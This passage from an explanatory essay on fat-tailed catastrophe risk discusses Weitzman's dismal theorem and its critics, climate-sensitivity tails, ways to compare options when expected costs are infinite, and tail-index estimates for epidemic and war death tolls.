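Millner argues that the sensitivity can also disappear. He replaces the standard utility function with one proportional to −(ν + c/η)^(1−η), where ν is a positive constant that keeps utility and marginal utility finite at zero consumption. He takes η = 4 and gives the logarithm of consumption a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has extremely fat tails. Raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the price of a guaranteed unit by a factor of about 100 million. When ν is above 1, the price hardly depends on it, so he suggests such values could be a good alternative.

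The stability depends on unrealistic preferences, though. Adding ν has the same effect as giving everyone an extra ην of consumption that no catastrophe can reduce, which for ν = 1 is four times what people consume today. Relative risk aversion at today's consumption then drops to 0.8, well below the usual 2 or 3. A person with nothing values an extra unit of consumption only about 2.4 times as much as a person today does, which few people would accept as a description of starvation. With ν = 0.001, risk aversion at today's consumption is close to 4, but the sensitivity returns.

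Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky which implies that if utility has a lower limit, sufficiently improbable events cannot change which of two policies is better. He takes this to show that the dismal theorem is not a problem for policy choice. However, Chichilnisky's theorem gives no figure for how improbable an event must be. If the worst outcome is a billion times as bad as an ordinary loss, a one-in-a-million chance of it can still reverse the ranking of two policies.

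A further complication arises when a government adds up the preferences of many people. In one of Millner's examples, every person's utility has a lower limit, but risk aversion varies across the population and has no upper limit. Total welfare can then be minus infinity even at a positive level of consumption, because a tiny minority are extraordinarily risk-averse. Millner uses this to question Nordhaus's appeal to the world's low spending on asteroid defence, since the few people who decide that spending are unlikely to include the most risk-averse. The example depends on risk aversion having no upper limit, which is hard to believe.

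### Where does the prior come from?

Weitzman's fat tail comes from a prior that represents almost complete ignorance about the spread of outcomes. Nordhaus objects that most of what scientists know about climate sensitivity comes from physics, and that until recently none of it came from statistical samples of past temperatures. He therefore sees little reason to model that knowledge as learning a parameter from repeated draws. He also cites a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that a finite upper limit on the uncertain parameter removes the infinite result.

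Millner is more sympathetic to using an ignorant prior, because an expert's opinion about climate sensitivity already reflects the climate data, and using it as a prior would count the same data twice. He has doubts about the form of the prior, which must not depend on the units of measurement. That requirement makes sense for the spread of a set of measured lengths, but it is much less clear why climate sensitivity should act as the spread of the distribution of consumption growth, as it does in Weitzman's model.

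He adds that maximum entropy, another well-known rule for expressing ignorance, leads to an exponential prior and a predictive distribution with a thin tail. The tail is thin only in that it falls faster than a power law. If log consumption is normal with an unknown spread, an exponential prior with rate 1 on that spread gives a tail that falls roughly as exp(−1.5|y|^(2/3)), which is still slower than exponential. The expected cost remains infinite, as in the earlier derivation with the same prior.

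Weitzman answers all such objections by asking which side assumes more. To support gradual emission cuts, Nordhaus must assume that the final distribution of welfare losses has a thin tail, even after allowing for every uncertainty about temperatures, damages and preferences. Weitzman doubts that anyone can know that. He compares the choice to buying fire insurance. If one expert advises full cover for a house, another thinks none is necessary, and both seem equally credible, the owner should lean towards buying cover, because an uninsured fire would be much worse than an unneeded policy. A policymaker who gives each model a 50% chance should likewise lean towards the fat-tailed one.

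That is reasonable advice when the losses are finite, but it fails when one model's losses are infinite. The average of a finite cost and an infinite one is infinite if the infinite one gets any positive weight. As in the asteroid problem, a one-in-a-billion chance that Weitzman is right would therefore lead to the same conclusion as a 50% chance.

### Does slow warming help?

Climate sensitivity describes where temperatures end up, possibly after thousands of years. Millner uses a simple model, suggested to him by Gerard Roe, to show what this means for any particular date. If carbon dioxide doubled overnight, warming after t years would be

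T(t) = S[1 − exp(−K√t/S)],

where S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. A higher S raises the final temperature, but the climate takes longer to get there, in proportion to S². As S goes to infinity, T(t) approaches K√t, which is finite. Warming at any given date therefore has a maximum, even if the tail of S is as fat as one likes.

Millner does not think this justifies the standard analysis, because consumption could fall to zero at some finite temperature. The usual damage functions leave people with something to consume even at temperatures that would boil blood. Since K√t keeps growing, warming would eventually have some chance of passing the temperature at which consumption reaches zero, and expected utility would again be minus infinity for η of 1 or more. This version of the result does not need a fat tail, because any chance of zero consumption is enough. It depends entirely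 on the utility function that Nordhaus and Pindyck reject.

A slow catastrophe might also give people time to learn and change course. Nordhaus made this point in 2009, and Weitzman called it "an article of faith" because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Weitzman wrote in the 2011 article that if the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and about 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialisation. He allowed that learning could in principle decide the debate, but said that no cost-benefit analysis had modelled it formally. Removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale would weaken his argument, but he knew of no workable way to do it.

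### How fat is the tail of climate sensitivity?

Weitzman took his temperature figures from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which put climate sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. The report cited 22 studies, each with its own probability distribution. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of these distributions and got 7°C. Judging from the shape of the tails, he put the chance of a sensitivity above 10°C at about 1%.

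He then widened the definition to include greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, for example from thawing permafrost. In the feedback formula above, a sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.828. One study estimated that the released gases would add 0.067, which brings the total to 0.895 and the sensitivity to about 11.5°C. The same addition raises 10°C to 22.6°C. So the wider measure has a 5% chance of exceeding 11.5°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 22.6°C. Weitzman rounds these temperatures down to 10°C and 20°C and calls the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

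They are also extremely sensitive to the assumed feedback from released gases. Adding 0.067 to the total feedback raises a climate sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C. But if the gases added 0.12 instead, the total feedback at the 1% level would reach 1, and the climate sensitivity at that level would go from 10°C to infinity.

Later evidence makes very high climate sensitivity less likely. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, which suggests a roughly 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, compared with Weitzman's 5% chance of exceeding 7°C. His feedback adjustment would turn 5°C into 6.9°C, compared with his 11.5°C. A Pareto curve with a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C has a tail index of about 4.5 and gives about a 0.2% chance of exceeding 10°C. Expected marginal utility would then be finite for η up to about 2.25 with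 DICE damages, but still only up to about 0.67 with the steeper damage function. The narrower range makes catastrophe much less likely, but using a Pareto curve beyond 5°C is as much an assumption as it was in 2009.

Nordhaus thinks even the original figures were too high, because Weitzman combined the studies wrongly. Suppose one researcher estimates an average from 10 observations and another from 10,000. Taking the mean of their upper limits gives a figure more than ten times too high, because the small sample counts as much as the large one. The right method is to combine the evidence first and then calculate the limit. Weitzman's method also fails if any study reports an infinite upper limit, because the average is then infinite. One of the 22 studies did report one, and Weitzman replaced it with another published figure, 8.2°C.

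Weitzman concedes that Nordhaus has a point in principle, but replies that most climate scientists see the studies as different models with different methods, not as repeated measurements from one correct model. He would find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C (the median of the studies' 5% levels) disturbing even if it were 2% instead of 5%. Pooling makes sense if the studies' errors are independent, but not if they share a mistake, such as leaving out the same feedback. The errors are presumably partly shared, which would put the tail between the two men's estimates.

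### A limit from the ice ages

Nordhaus also looks for a hard upper limit on climate sensitivity in the Vostok ice core from Antarctica, which records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, but each affects the other: carbon dioxide warms the planet, and a warmer planet releases more carbon dioxide. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide attributes both effects to carbon dioxide, so it overstates climate sensitivity and can serve as an upper limit. The regression gives 12.95°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, or 10.8°C after correcting for stronger warming near the poles. To be safe, Nordhaus would cut off the distribution at about 12°C, which rules out strong tail dominance.

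The statistical error around 10.8°C is small, about 0.3°C, but it measures only how well the regression fits the ice ages. Carbon dioxide stayed below 300 parts per million over the past 800,000 years, as Weitzman points out, and by 2011 it was above 390. A limit estimated from cold periods may not hold in a much hotter world with different feedbacks. A cutoff at 12°C is also worryingly high, since the heat-stress estimate has half of humanity living with potentially lethal conditions at about that temperature. The cutoff makes the expected cost finite only if some consumption would survive at 12°C.

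### What economic disasters show

A more direct approach skips temperature and measures how often consumption collapses. Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, using every ten-year period for which he had data, 6,543 in all. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the periods, and the average fall among those was 30%. It fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of the periods. The worst case was Liberia, which lost 89% of its output per person between 1984 and 1994, during its civil war. Wars and oil-market collapses account for most of the 20 largest falls. Only one of the 25 deadliest natural disasters, a 1978 earthquake in Iran, coincided with a major economic collapse, and he attributes that collapse to the revolution and the oil market.

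He then fitted a power law to the falls. The estimated slope is 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for the most extreme ones. Taking 3 as representative, he concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for expected marginal utility to be infinite, which is more than economists usually assume.

That last step contains a slip. The slope he estimated describes the chance of falling below a given level of consumption, and in his own model that chance falls in proportion to c^(b+1). A slope of 3 therefore means b = 2, and expected marginal utility is infinite once η reaches 3. For the worst disasters the slope is 2.4, so it is infinite once η reaches 2.4. Both values of η are within the usual range, so the data are much less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests.

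They are not strong evidence for Weitzman either. The periods overlap, so the true errors are larger than the reported ones, and every observation at the far end of the main sample comes from Liberia. No country came close to zero. National disasters also may not be a guide to a global one, since a country at war can still receive food and money from outside, which the world as a whole cannot.

### Tests on the social cost of carbon

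In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) test the theorem on the social cost of carbon, the figure governments use for the damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They reason that if the theorem holds, the distribution of this cost should have a tail index below one, and therefore no finite average.

They ran DICE, FUND and PAGE, three models that the Obama administration had used, 100,000 times each, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. They then estimated the tail index from the largest results, using six estimators and cutoffs ranging from the top 10 results to the top 10%. The next table gives some of their estimates for η = 1. The columns are rates of time preference, the yearly discount applied to future welfare only because it comes later. In the FUND and PAGE estimates, losses to poor regions count for more than equal losses to rich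 ones.

| Model and estimator | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, maximum likelihood | 6.6 | 9.0 | 17.1 |
| PAGE, maximum likelihood | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| FUND, maximum likelihood | 0.54 | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| FUND, quantile-quantile | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.4 |

FUND shows signs of an infinite average when the discount rate is low, while DICE and PAGE show none at any setting. A high rate gives almost no weight to the distant future, when the worst warming occurs. Without the extra weight on poor regions, the maximum likelihood estimate for FUND at a 1% discount rate rises from 0.62 to 1.00, almost exactly on the border between an infinite and a finite average.

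Anthoff and Tol attribute the difference between DICE and FUND to how the models treat damages. In DICE, damages are a percentage of income, so some income always remains. In FUND, damages are an amount subtracted from income and can take nearly all of it. PAGE also subtracts damages, but its builders gave each uncertain input a highest and a lowest possible value. Those limits make its tail thin, so the thin tail is not evidence about how bad climate change could be.

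They also collected 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers. The tail index of these estimates is between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on the estimator and the weight given to each paper. In the 2021 version, they conclude that they cannot reject the theorem using these estimates. *Testing the dismal theorem* (2022), the journal version, goes slightly further and reports "qualified support" for the theorem in its abstract. But published estimates are not random draws from a distribution of possible damages. Many come from the same few models, and they differ partly because economists disagree about discounting. An index near 1 may be a better measure of that disagreement than of the chance of catastrophe.

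Every model run uses a fixed model with input distributions that somebody chose, but Weitzman's argument is about not knowing whether those choices are right. A thin tail in DICE therefore cannot refute his argument, and a fat tail in FUND cannot prove that the real expected cost is infinite. The estimates also depend on where the tail begins. At the middle settings, FUND's tail index is below one only when estimated from roughly the largest 0.5% of results, and it rises quickly as smaller results are included.

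The test can show whether an average from a particular model is safe to use. If the tail index is below one, the average is unsafe because it would not settle with more runs. Anthoff and Tol recommend running the test routinely before a model's results influence policy. They consider the discount rates behind the official American figures high enough to avoid the problem, but only some of their own estimates for FUND support this. At constant discount rates of 2.5% and 3%, the tail index is 1.03 and 1.27 by maximum likelihood, but 0.88 and 0.85 by the quantile-quantile estimator.

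## How can options be compared when expected cost is infinite?

An infinite expected cost describes a single situation, but a policymaker has to choose between several. Nordhaus points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. It assigns a cost to uncertainty about the future but does not compare outcomes with and without emissions cuts.

### Infinite costs and finite benefits

Suppose that a government faces one loss from the running example, the Pareto loss with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of $1 million. It can build a barrier that absorbs the first $100 million of damage. The barrier does nothing about damage beyond that, so the expected loss is infinite with or without it. But the barrier saves the smaller of the loss and $100 million, and in millions of dollars the average saving is

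1 + ∫ x^(−0.5) dx, taken from 1 to 100, which equals 19.

A government that cares only about averages should build the barrier if it costs less than $19 million. The far tail does not affect the decision because the barrier does not change it.

Nordhaus makes the same point in general terms, writing expected welfare as V(Z), where Z is the policy. At the best policy, the slope of V is zero, and the tail can dominate V without dominating its slope. If asteroids have an infinite expected cost but no policy could stop the worst ones, those asteroids don't affect which policy is best. Strictly speaking, an infinite V has no slope, so to compare two policies, the analyst has to subtract one's outcomes from the other's before averaging.

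If the government replaces the barrier with a warning system that has a 50% chance of preventing the loss altogether, the expected loss is still infinite, so comparing the averages with and without the system gives a tie. Subtracting the losses before averaging gives an infinite average saving, which would make the system worth any price. Neither answer helps the government. Emission cuts resemble the warning system more than the barrier, because they lower the chance of extreme warming. Nordhaus's point therefore shows that an infinite expected cost doesn't always matter, but not that it is irrelevant to climate policy.

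### Stochastic dominance

One option has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its chance of a loss above x is no higher for any x, and is lower for at least one. Chen and Wang note that this comparison uses no averages, so it still works when expected losses are infinite. A free warning system dominates doing nothing because it halves the chance of a loss above x, for every x.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates dominance with two tickets on a fair coin toss. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The second ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing a dominated option.

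Dominance often fails to rank the options. If the warning system costs $5 million, the government is certain to lose more than $4 million with it, compared with a 50% chance without it. But the system also reduces the chance of losing more than $1 billion from 3.2% to 1.6%. Neither option dominates, and the same is true of almost any precaution with a definite cost and an uncertain benefit.

### The overtaking criterion

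For such cases, Chen and Wang adapt a method that economists use to compare infinite streams of consumption. Let v(x) measure how bad a loss of x is. An agent prefers X to Y if

∫₀¹ [v(VaR of X at level p) − v(VaR of Y at level p)] dp < 0

The formula pairs the two options' outcomes by quantile, mildest with mildest and worst with worst, and adds up the differences. When both averages are finite, it gives the same ranking as expected utility. It also agrees with dominance, since a dominant option never has the higher quantile.

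To apply the method to a barrier that costs $10 million, let v(x) = x. Without the barrier, the government loses 1/(1−p)² million dollars at level p. With it, the government loses $10 million at every level up to 90%, and $90 million less than it otherwise would at every level above that. Averaged over all levels, the barrier costs $10 million and prevents $19 million in losses. The differences therefore add up to 10 − 19 = −9, so the government should build the barrier, even though dominance doesn't decide between the two options.

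The criterion is much less helpful when an option changes the far tail. By this criterion, the warning system is again worth any price. The tail can also determine the ranking regardless of the rest of the distribution. A second Pareto loss, with a tail index of 0.9 and a minimum of $1 billion, has a median of $2.2 billion, compared with $4 million for the running example, and is larger at every percentile up to about the 99.96th. The criterion still ranks it as the better option, because the running example's quantiles grow much faster beyond that point. Yet if the analyst counts only losses up to $100 trillion, the second loss has the higher average, at $19 billion against $10 billion. The order reverses only when the analyst includes losses above about $600 trillion, roughly six times the world's yearly output.

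### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney argues that dominance can settle far more choices than it appears to. For example, a gamble might have a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither this gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other. But suppose the person choosing cares about the total value in the world and is unsure how much there is already. Let β be the probability density of this background value, measured in lives.

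For any total x, the gamble helps if the background is up to two lives short of x and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if the background is up to one life above x and the gamble fails. The gamble therefore dominates if, for every x,

½ ∫ β(y) dy from x−2 to x > ½ ∫ β(y) dy from x to x+1.

The interval on the left is twice as wide, so the condition holds if β never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. A distribution that is wide enough and has exponential or fatter tails meets this requirement.

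Tarsney uses a Laplace distribution in one example, which falls exponentially on both sides of a central peak. He sets its width so that the background has a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of the centre. The gamble still has a 50% chance of losing one life, but the chance of success now varies.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success needed for a higher expected value | Chance of success needed for dominance |
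|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance is almost as demanding as expected value. For the long shot, it leaves much more room to refuse.

Tarsney's theorems cover options with finitely many possible payoffs, which excludes a Pareto loss. The same method still works for the running example, though. Suppose that the government can pay c to remove the loss L entirely, and that its uncertainty about the rest of its finances follows a Laplace distribution with scale s. Paying dominates keeping the loss if c is less than

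−s ln E[exp(−L/s)],

which is about √(πms) when s is much larger than the minimum loss, m. If s is $1 trillion, so that the government is 95% sure of the rest of its finances to within about $3 trillion, the limit is about $1.8 billion. A government that refused to pay $1 billion would have a lower chance of reaching every possible level of total wealth. It may also pay more than $1.8 billion, since keeping the loss never dominates paying, whatever the price.

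An infinite expected cost thus becomes a finite minimum payment. This payment still depends on s, and rises to about $18 billion if s is raised to $100 trillion. The width of the background uncertainty acts much like a soft upper limit on the loss.

The method also requires the background to be independent of the loss, which is implausible for a catastrophe that would wreck the rest of the economy. For bounded gambles, *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) finds that a higher average is not enough for dominance if the background has a heavy lower tail but a thin upper tail. In that case, paying a sure amount to avoid an unlikely loss sharply reduces the chance of the very best totals, and avoiding the loss cannot make up for that reduction.

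Tarsney's main source of background uncertainty is the size of the universe. He uses a prior from cosmology in which the probability density of the universe's volume V falls as V^(−5/3). This gives a tail index of two-thirds, so the background itself has an infinite average.

Tarsney uses a thought experiment to defend the odd-seeming idea that distant galaxies should affect a choice between two local projects. Methuselah, the only being in the universe, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable until he learns that, whichever he chooses, a box will add or subtract a random number of years, typically thousands. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years, so he has no reason left to refuse it. This argument is persuasive for someone who cares about the total value in the universe, but a finance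 ministry does not care about that total.

### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

The dismal theorem resembles a St. Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes, because in both the stakes rise at least as fast as the probabilities fall. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that players value the logarithm of the prize, which makes the game worth $4. But Chen and Wang point out that it is easy to design another game for which this solution fails. If the prizes are e^2, e^4, e^8, e^16 and so on (about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million), the expected logarithm is infinite too. For any utility function without an upper limit, a similar game has infinite expected utility.

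Dominance gives more sensible answers than expected value here, even without background uncertainty. Under dominance, a player may choose $100 over the original game, while under expected value the player must choose the game. If a second version adds $1 to every prize, the player must prefer it under dominance, but the two versions are equal under expected value.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, raises a similar problem without an infinite expected value. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until even a tiny chance that he is honest makes the expected gain enormous. A sufficiently terrible threat can make the expected loss enormous in the same way.

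The problem also arises in serious arguments about the long-term future. Tarsney cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives, which would make even a 10^(−30) chance of securing that future worth more in expectation than any ordinary good deed. Under Tarsney's rule, someone may instead save one life for certain if the chance of securing the future is small enough. If the middle half of the background distribution spans a billion lives, the threshold is roughly one in a billion, however large the payoff. Above the threshold, dominance can require accepting gambles most people would consider absurd. Tarsney accepts this because he finds the case for dominance stronger than intuitions about such gambles.

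### The cost of bounded utility

Bounded utility avoids both problems. If no outcome can be worse than some limit B, a catastrophe with probability p adds at most pB to the expected loss. The answer then depends on B, as it did for climate change. A limit also has strange effects on choices between very large losses.

Suppose the badness of a loss is v(L) = 1 − exp(−L/K), with K equal to $1 trillion. Removing the running example's loss is then worth about $1.8 billion, the same as in the Laplace calculation. But a loss of $10 trillion already has 99.995% of the maximum badness. A government certain to lose $10 trillion would therefore accept a gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing nothing and a 99.99% chance of losing $100 trillion. Any bounded measure eventually flattens out, so it leads to gambles like this at some level of loss. Raising the limit moves them to larger losses but also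 gives more weight to tiny probabilities.

A finite limit can still justify a lot of spending. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that uses the value of a statistical life. Some versions of the calculation support spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight.

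### Precaution against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) rejects cost-benefit analysis for actions that might cause ruin, meaning irreversible harm on a global scale. Under this rule, nobody should take such an action unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and its proponents bear the burden of proof. The paper still recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local.

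Part of their argument is that small risks accumulate. An action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks acceptable once, but after 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is 99.3%. This holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If each repetition had half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its cost is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. This argument has the same problem as the warning system, because if every option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected cost. They reply that some risks are practically zero, because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They also reject the complaint that their rule would stop people from crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death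 does not spread to everyone else.

Under the rule in "The Precautionary Principle", the choice between options depends almost entirely on which harms could spread. The paper treats small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk but calls for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants and enter much of the food supply. Whether such crops could cause global ruin is a biological question that the mathematics of fat tails cannot answer.

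A more serious objection is that precautions can have fat-tailed risks of their own. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, finds some economic support for research into "fast geoengineering preparedness", meaning the ability to cool the planet quickly in an emergency. But such cooling could have global side effects. Taleb and colleagues would also apply their rule to large-scale nuclear power, so the rule could forbid replacing most fossil fuels with nuclear power as well as continuing to burn fossil fuels.

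Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that preventive action can create new systemic risks, and they prefer removing the cause of a threat to adding a new intervention. For climate change, that means burning less fossil fuel, but people would still need energy from other sources. If two sources differ only in their chance of ruin, dominance favours the one with the lower chance. If they also differ in cost or in smaller harms, someone has to decide how much a reduction in the chance of ruin is worth. Leigh similarly argues that expected values are hard to apply to extinction when nobody knows the probabilities, but that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean losing a disciplined way to account for the scale of the loss.

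## Are deaths in wars and pandemics so fat-tailed that they have no average?

The choice between options often depends on how fat the tail is, but so far the tail index has mostly been an assumption. Wars and epidemics are good cases for estimating it from data, because historians have recorded their death tolls for more than two thousand years. Chen and Wang list both among the phenomena that researchers have fitted with infinite-mean models.

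Deaths, like money, have an upper limit, so the dispute is only about whether recorded death tolls follow a curve with an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) argue in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that death tolls from epidemics do. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least about 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all deaths on the list.

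### How to estimate a tail index

The simplest tool is the Hill estimator, which uses only the k largest observations. If X₁ is the largest, X₂ the second largest and so on, the estimate is

ξ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/X_k) + ln(X₂/X_k) + … + ln(X_k/X_k)].

This is the average distance, on a logarithmic scale, between the k largest events and the smallest of them. It works because the average of ln(X/u) equals 1/α for a Pareto loss above a threshold u. The next table applies the formula to Cirillo and Taleb's list.

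| Smallest epidemic included | Number of epidemics | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 deaths | 25 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 million deaths | 18 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 6.5 million deaths | 8 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 18.5 million deaths | 5 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The estimate depends heavily on where the tail is taken to begin, and when only five epidemics are left, it crosses the border between an infinite and a finite average. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) emphasises another weakness of the formula. Every term is the logarithm of a number no smaller than one, so the estimate can never be negative, and it is zero only if all the observations are equal. Even lognormal data, whose true ξ is zero, give a positive estimate. Because the method assumes a fat tail, a positive estimate is not evidence of one.

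Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution avoids that assumption. Above a threshold u, its formula is

P(X > x, given X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where β is a scale that the analyst estimates together with ξ. The fit can return a ξ of zero or less if the tail is thin or has an upper limit. When β equals ξu, the formula reduces to an ordinary Pareto distribution. Other values of β let the curve bend just above the threshold, so at 200,000 deaths this method gives a lower ξ than the Hill estimator does.

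The fit becomes accurate only as the threshold rises, but a higher threshold leaves fewer events to fit. For a large sample, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With 25 events and a ξ near 1.6, the standard error is about 0.52.

A third method, the maximum-to-sum plot, tracks the largest observation's share of the running total as observations are added. If the average is finite, this share should shrink toward zero. In the epidemic list, the Black Death makes up 65% of all deaths up to that point and 39% by the end, and Cirillo and Taleb take the failure to reach zero as a sign of an infinite average. But the share can shrink very slowly even when the average is finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics at a time from a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, the share didn't reach zero either.

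### The evidence on pandemics

For their main estimate, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths, which make up 34.7% of their data. They first transformed the data because deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the transformation hardly changes any recorded death toll. The fit gives ξ = 1.62 (standard error 0.52), or a tail index of about 0.62.

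A rough 95% interval for ξ is 1.62 ± 1.96 × 0.52, or 0.60 to 2.64, which corresponds to α between 0.38 and 1.66. The interval includes both finite-mean and infinite-mean values. The variance is finite only if ξ is below 0.5, and the whole interval is above that.

In a footnote, Cirillo and Taleb concede that more data could make the average finite. They prefer to treat it as infinite because of the maximum-to-sum plot and the Hill estimates, but neither can settle the question, for the reasons given above. If ξ is 1.62, they would need about 70 epidemics above the threshold, almost three times as many as they have, for the interval around ξ to exclude 1.

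They also tested whether unreliable records could explain the result. They made 10,000 copies of the list and randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% in either direction. ξ was above one in every copy, averaging 1.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Removing between one and seven epidemics at random led to the same conclusion.

Small recording errors therefore matter much less than having only 25 large epidemics. The small sample produces a standard error five times as large as the variation from altering the death tolls. However, the test changed the tolls by little compared with the real uncertainty about some of these events, such as the Spanish flu, for which estimates range from 17 million to 100 million deaths.

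### A lognormal fits as well

Corral fitted two curves to the same 72 epidemics. A lognormal truncated below 1,000 deaths fits all 72 well, with a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.94 (a low value would indicate a poor fit). A power law passes the test only for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, which leaves 43 epidemics and gives an α of 0.34.

Corral then compared the two curves directly. For the 21 largest epidemics, the lognormal does not fit significantly better than the power law, so the simpler power law is preferable. When smaller epidemics are included, the lognormal does fit significantly better. Corral found the same pattern in simulated lognormal data, where the power law remained acceptable, on average, for the 23 largest epidemics, so the pattern does not establish that the far tail is a power law.

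The estimates of α also suggest a lognormal rather than a power law. They rise from 0.34 to 0.45 as the threshold goes from 33,000 to about 360,000 deaths, and exceed one at the highest thresholds. A power law would give roughly the same α at every threshold, while a lognormal would give higher values as the threshold rises. The last part of the rise is weak evidence, though, because with five epidemics the standard error of α is nearly 0.5. An estimate of 1.03 is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.62.

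A more serious problem is that the lognormal fits better because of the smaller epidemics, which are the most likely to be missing from the list. The first half of the list, which runs to 1813, includes only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths. Corral mentions a history of epidemics in Spain that includes ten with more than 10,000 deaths, none of them on Cirillo and Taleb's list. If many small epidemics are missing, the curve flattens at its lower end, and a true power law starts to look like a lognormal. Corral repeated the analysis with the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, a more even record that excludes the Black Death, and got similar results. But small epidemics are probably missing from those centuries too.

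Corral thinks a power law is plausible on theoretical grounds. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks stay small if R is below one and can grow without limit if it is above one. When R is exactly one, the total number of infections has a power-law tail with an α of 0.5. Large epidemics provoke countermeasures, which could push R down towards one and produce such a tail. Corral regards this model as highly simplified, and he objects only that the historical data don't confirm a power law.

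Cirillo and Taleb do not appear to have published a reply to Corral, but their paper contains a partial answer, that risk management should concentrate on extremes. Corral accepts that assuming a power law is the more cautious choice, but points out that whether it is cautious is a separate question from whether the data support it. Even his lognormal gives an expected final toll of about 109 million for an epidemic that has already killed a million people, five times the average of the 18 recorded epidemics that reached a million.

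### A longer list of epidemics

A larger dataset gives a similar index with a smaller error. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out later ones so that vaccines and modern treatments would not affect the results. A generalized Pareto fit to the 151 epidemics that killed more than one person per million per year gives ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71. The large-sample formula puts the standard error at about 0.2, so the interval for ξ runs from about 1.02 to 1.78 and just excludes a finite average. Changing each figure at random by up to 50% made little difference to the fitted curve.

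However, Marani and colleagues measured intensity (deaths per year as a share of the world's population), not total deaths. The third plague pandemic lasted from 1855 to 1960 and killed about 18.5 million people, roughly a third of the Spanish flu's toll on Cirillo and Taleb's list, but its intensity was only about a fortieth as high. An infinite average for intensity therefore doesn't imply one for total deaths.

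Estimates of this dataset's far tail also depend heavily on which years are used. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum post, groups the data by year, fits Pareto curves and extrapolates them to human extinction. The estimated chance of extinction is 0.08% a year when the curve is fitted to the years in which epidemics killed at least 1.31% of the world's population, but less than 1 in 10^33 when it is fitted to only the two worst years. A commenter who had analysed the same data reported that a power law with a cutoff fitted well, because the dataset contains fewer of the most severe pandemics than a pure power law predicts.

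### The evidence on wars

Wars provide more data. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 deaths each, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Above a threshold of 25,000 deaths, which 331 conflicts exceed, they estimate ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. The average is finite only if ξ is below one, and the interval of 1.26 to 1.74 is well above that. They also drew new samples at random from the same conflicts, and ξ was one or less in under 0.5% of those samples. In a separate test that removed up to 10% of the large conflicts, ξ fell below one only when most of those removed were among the very largest, such as the two world wars.

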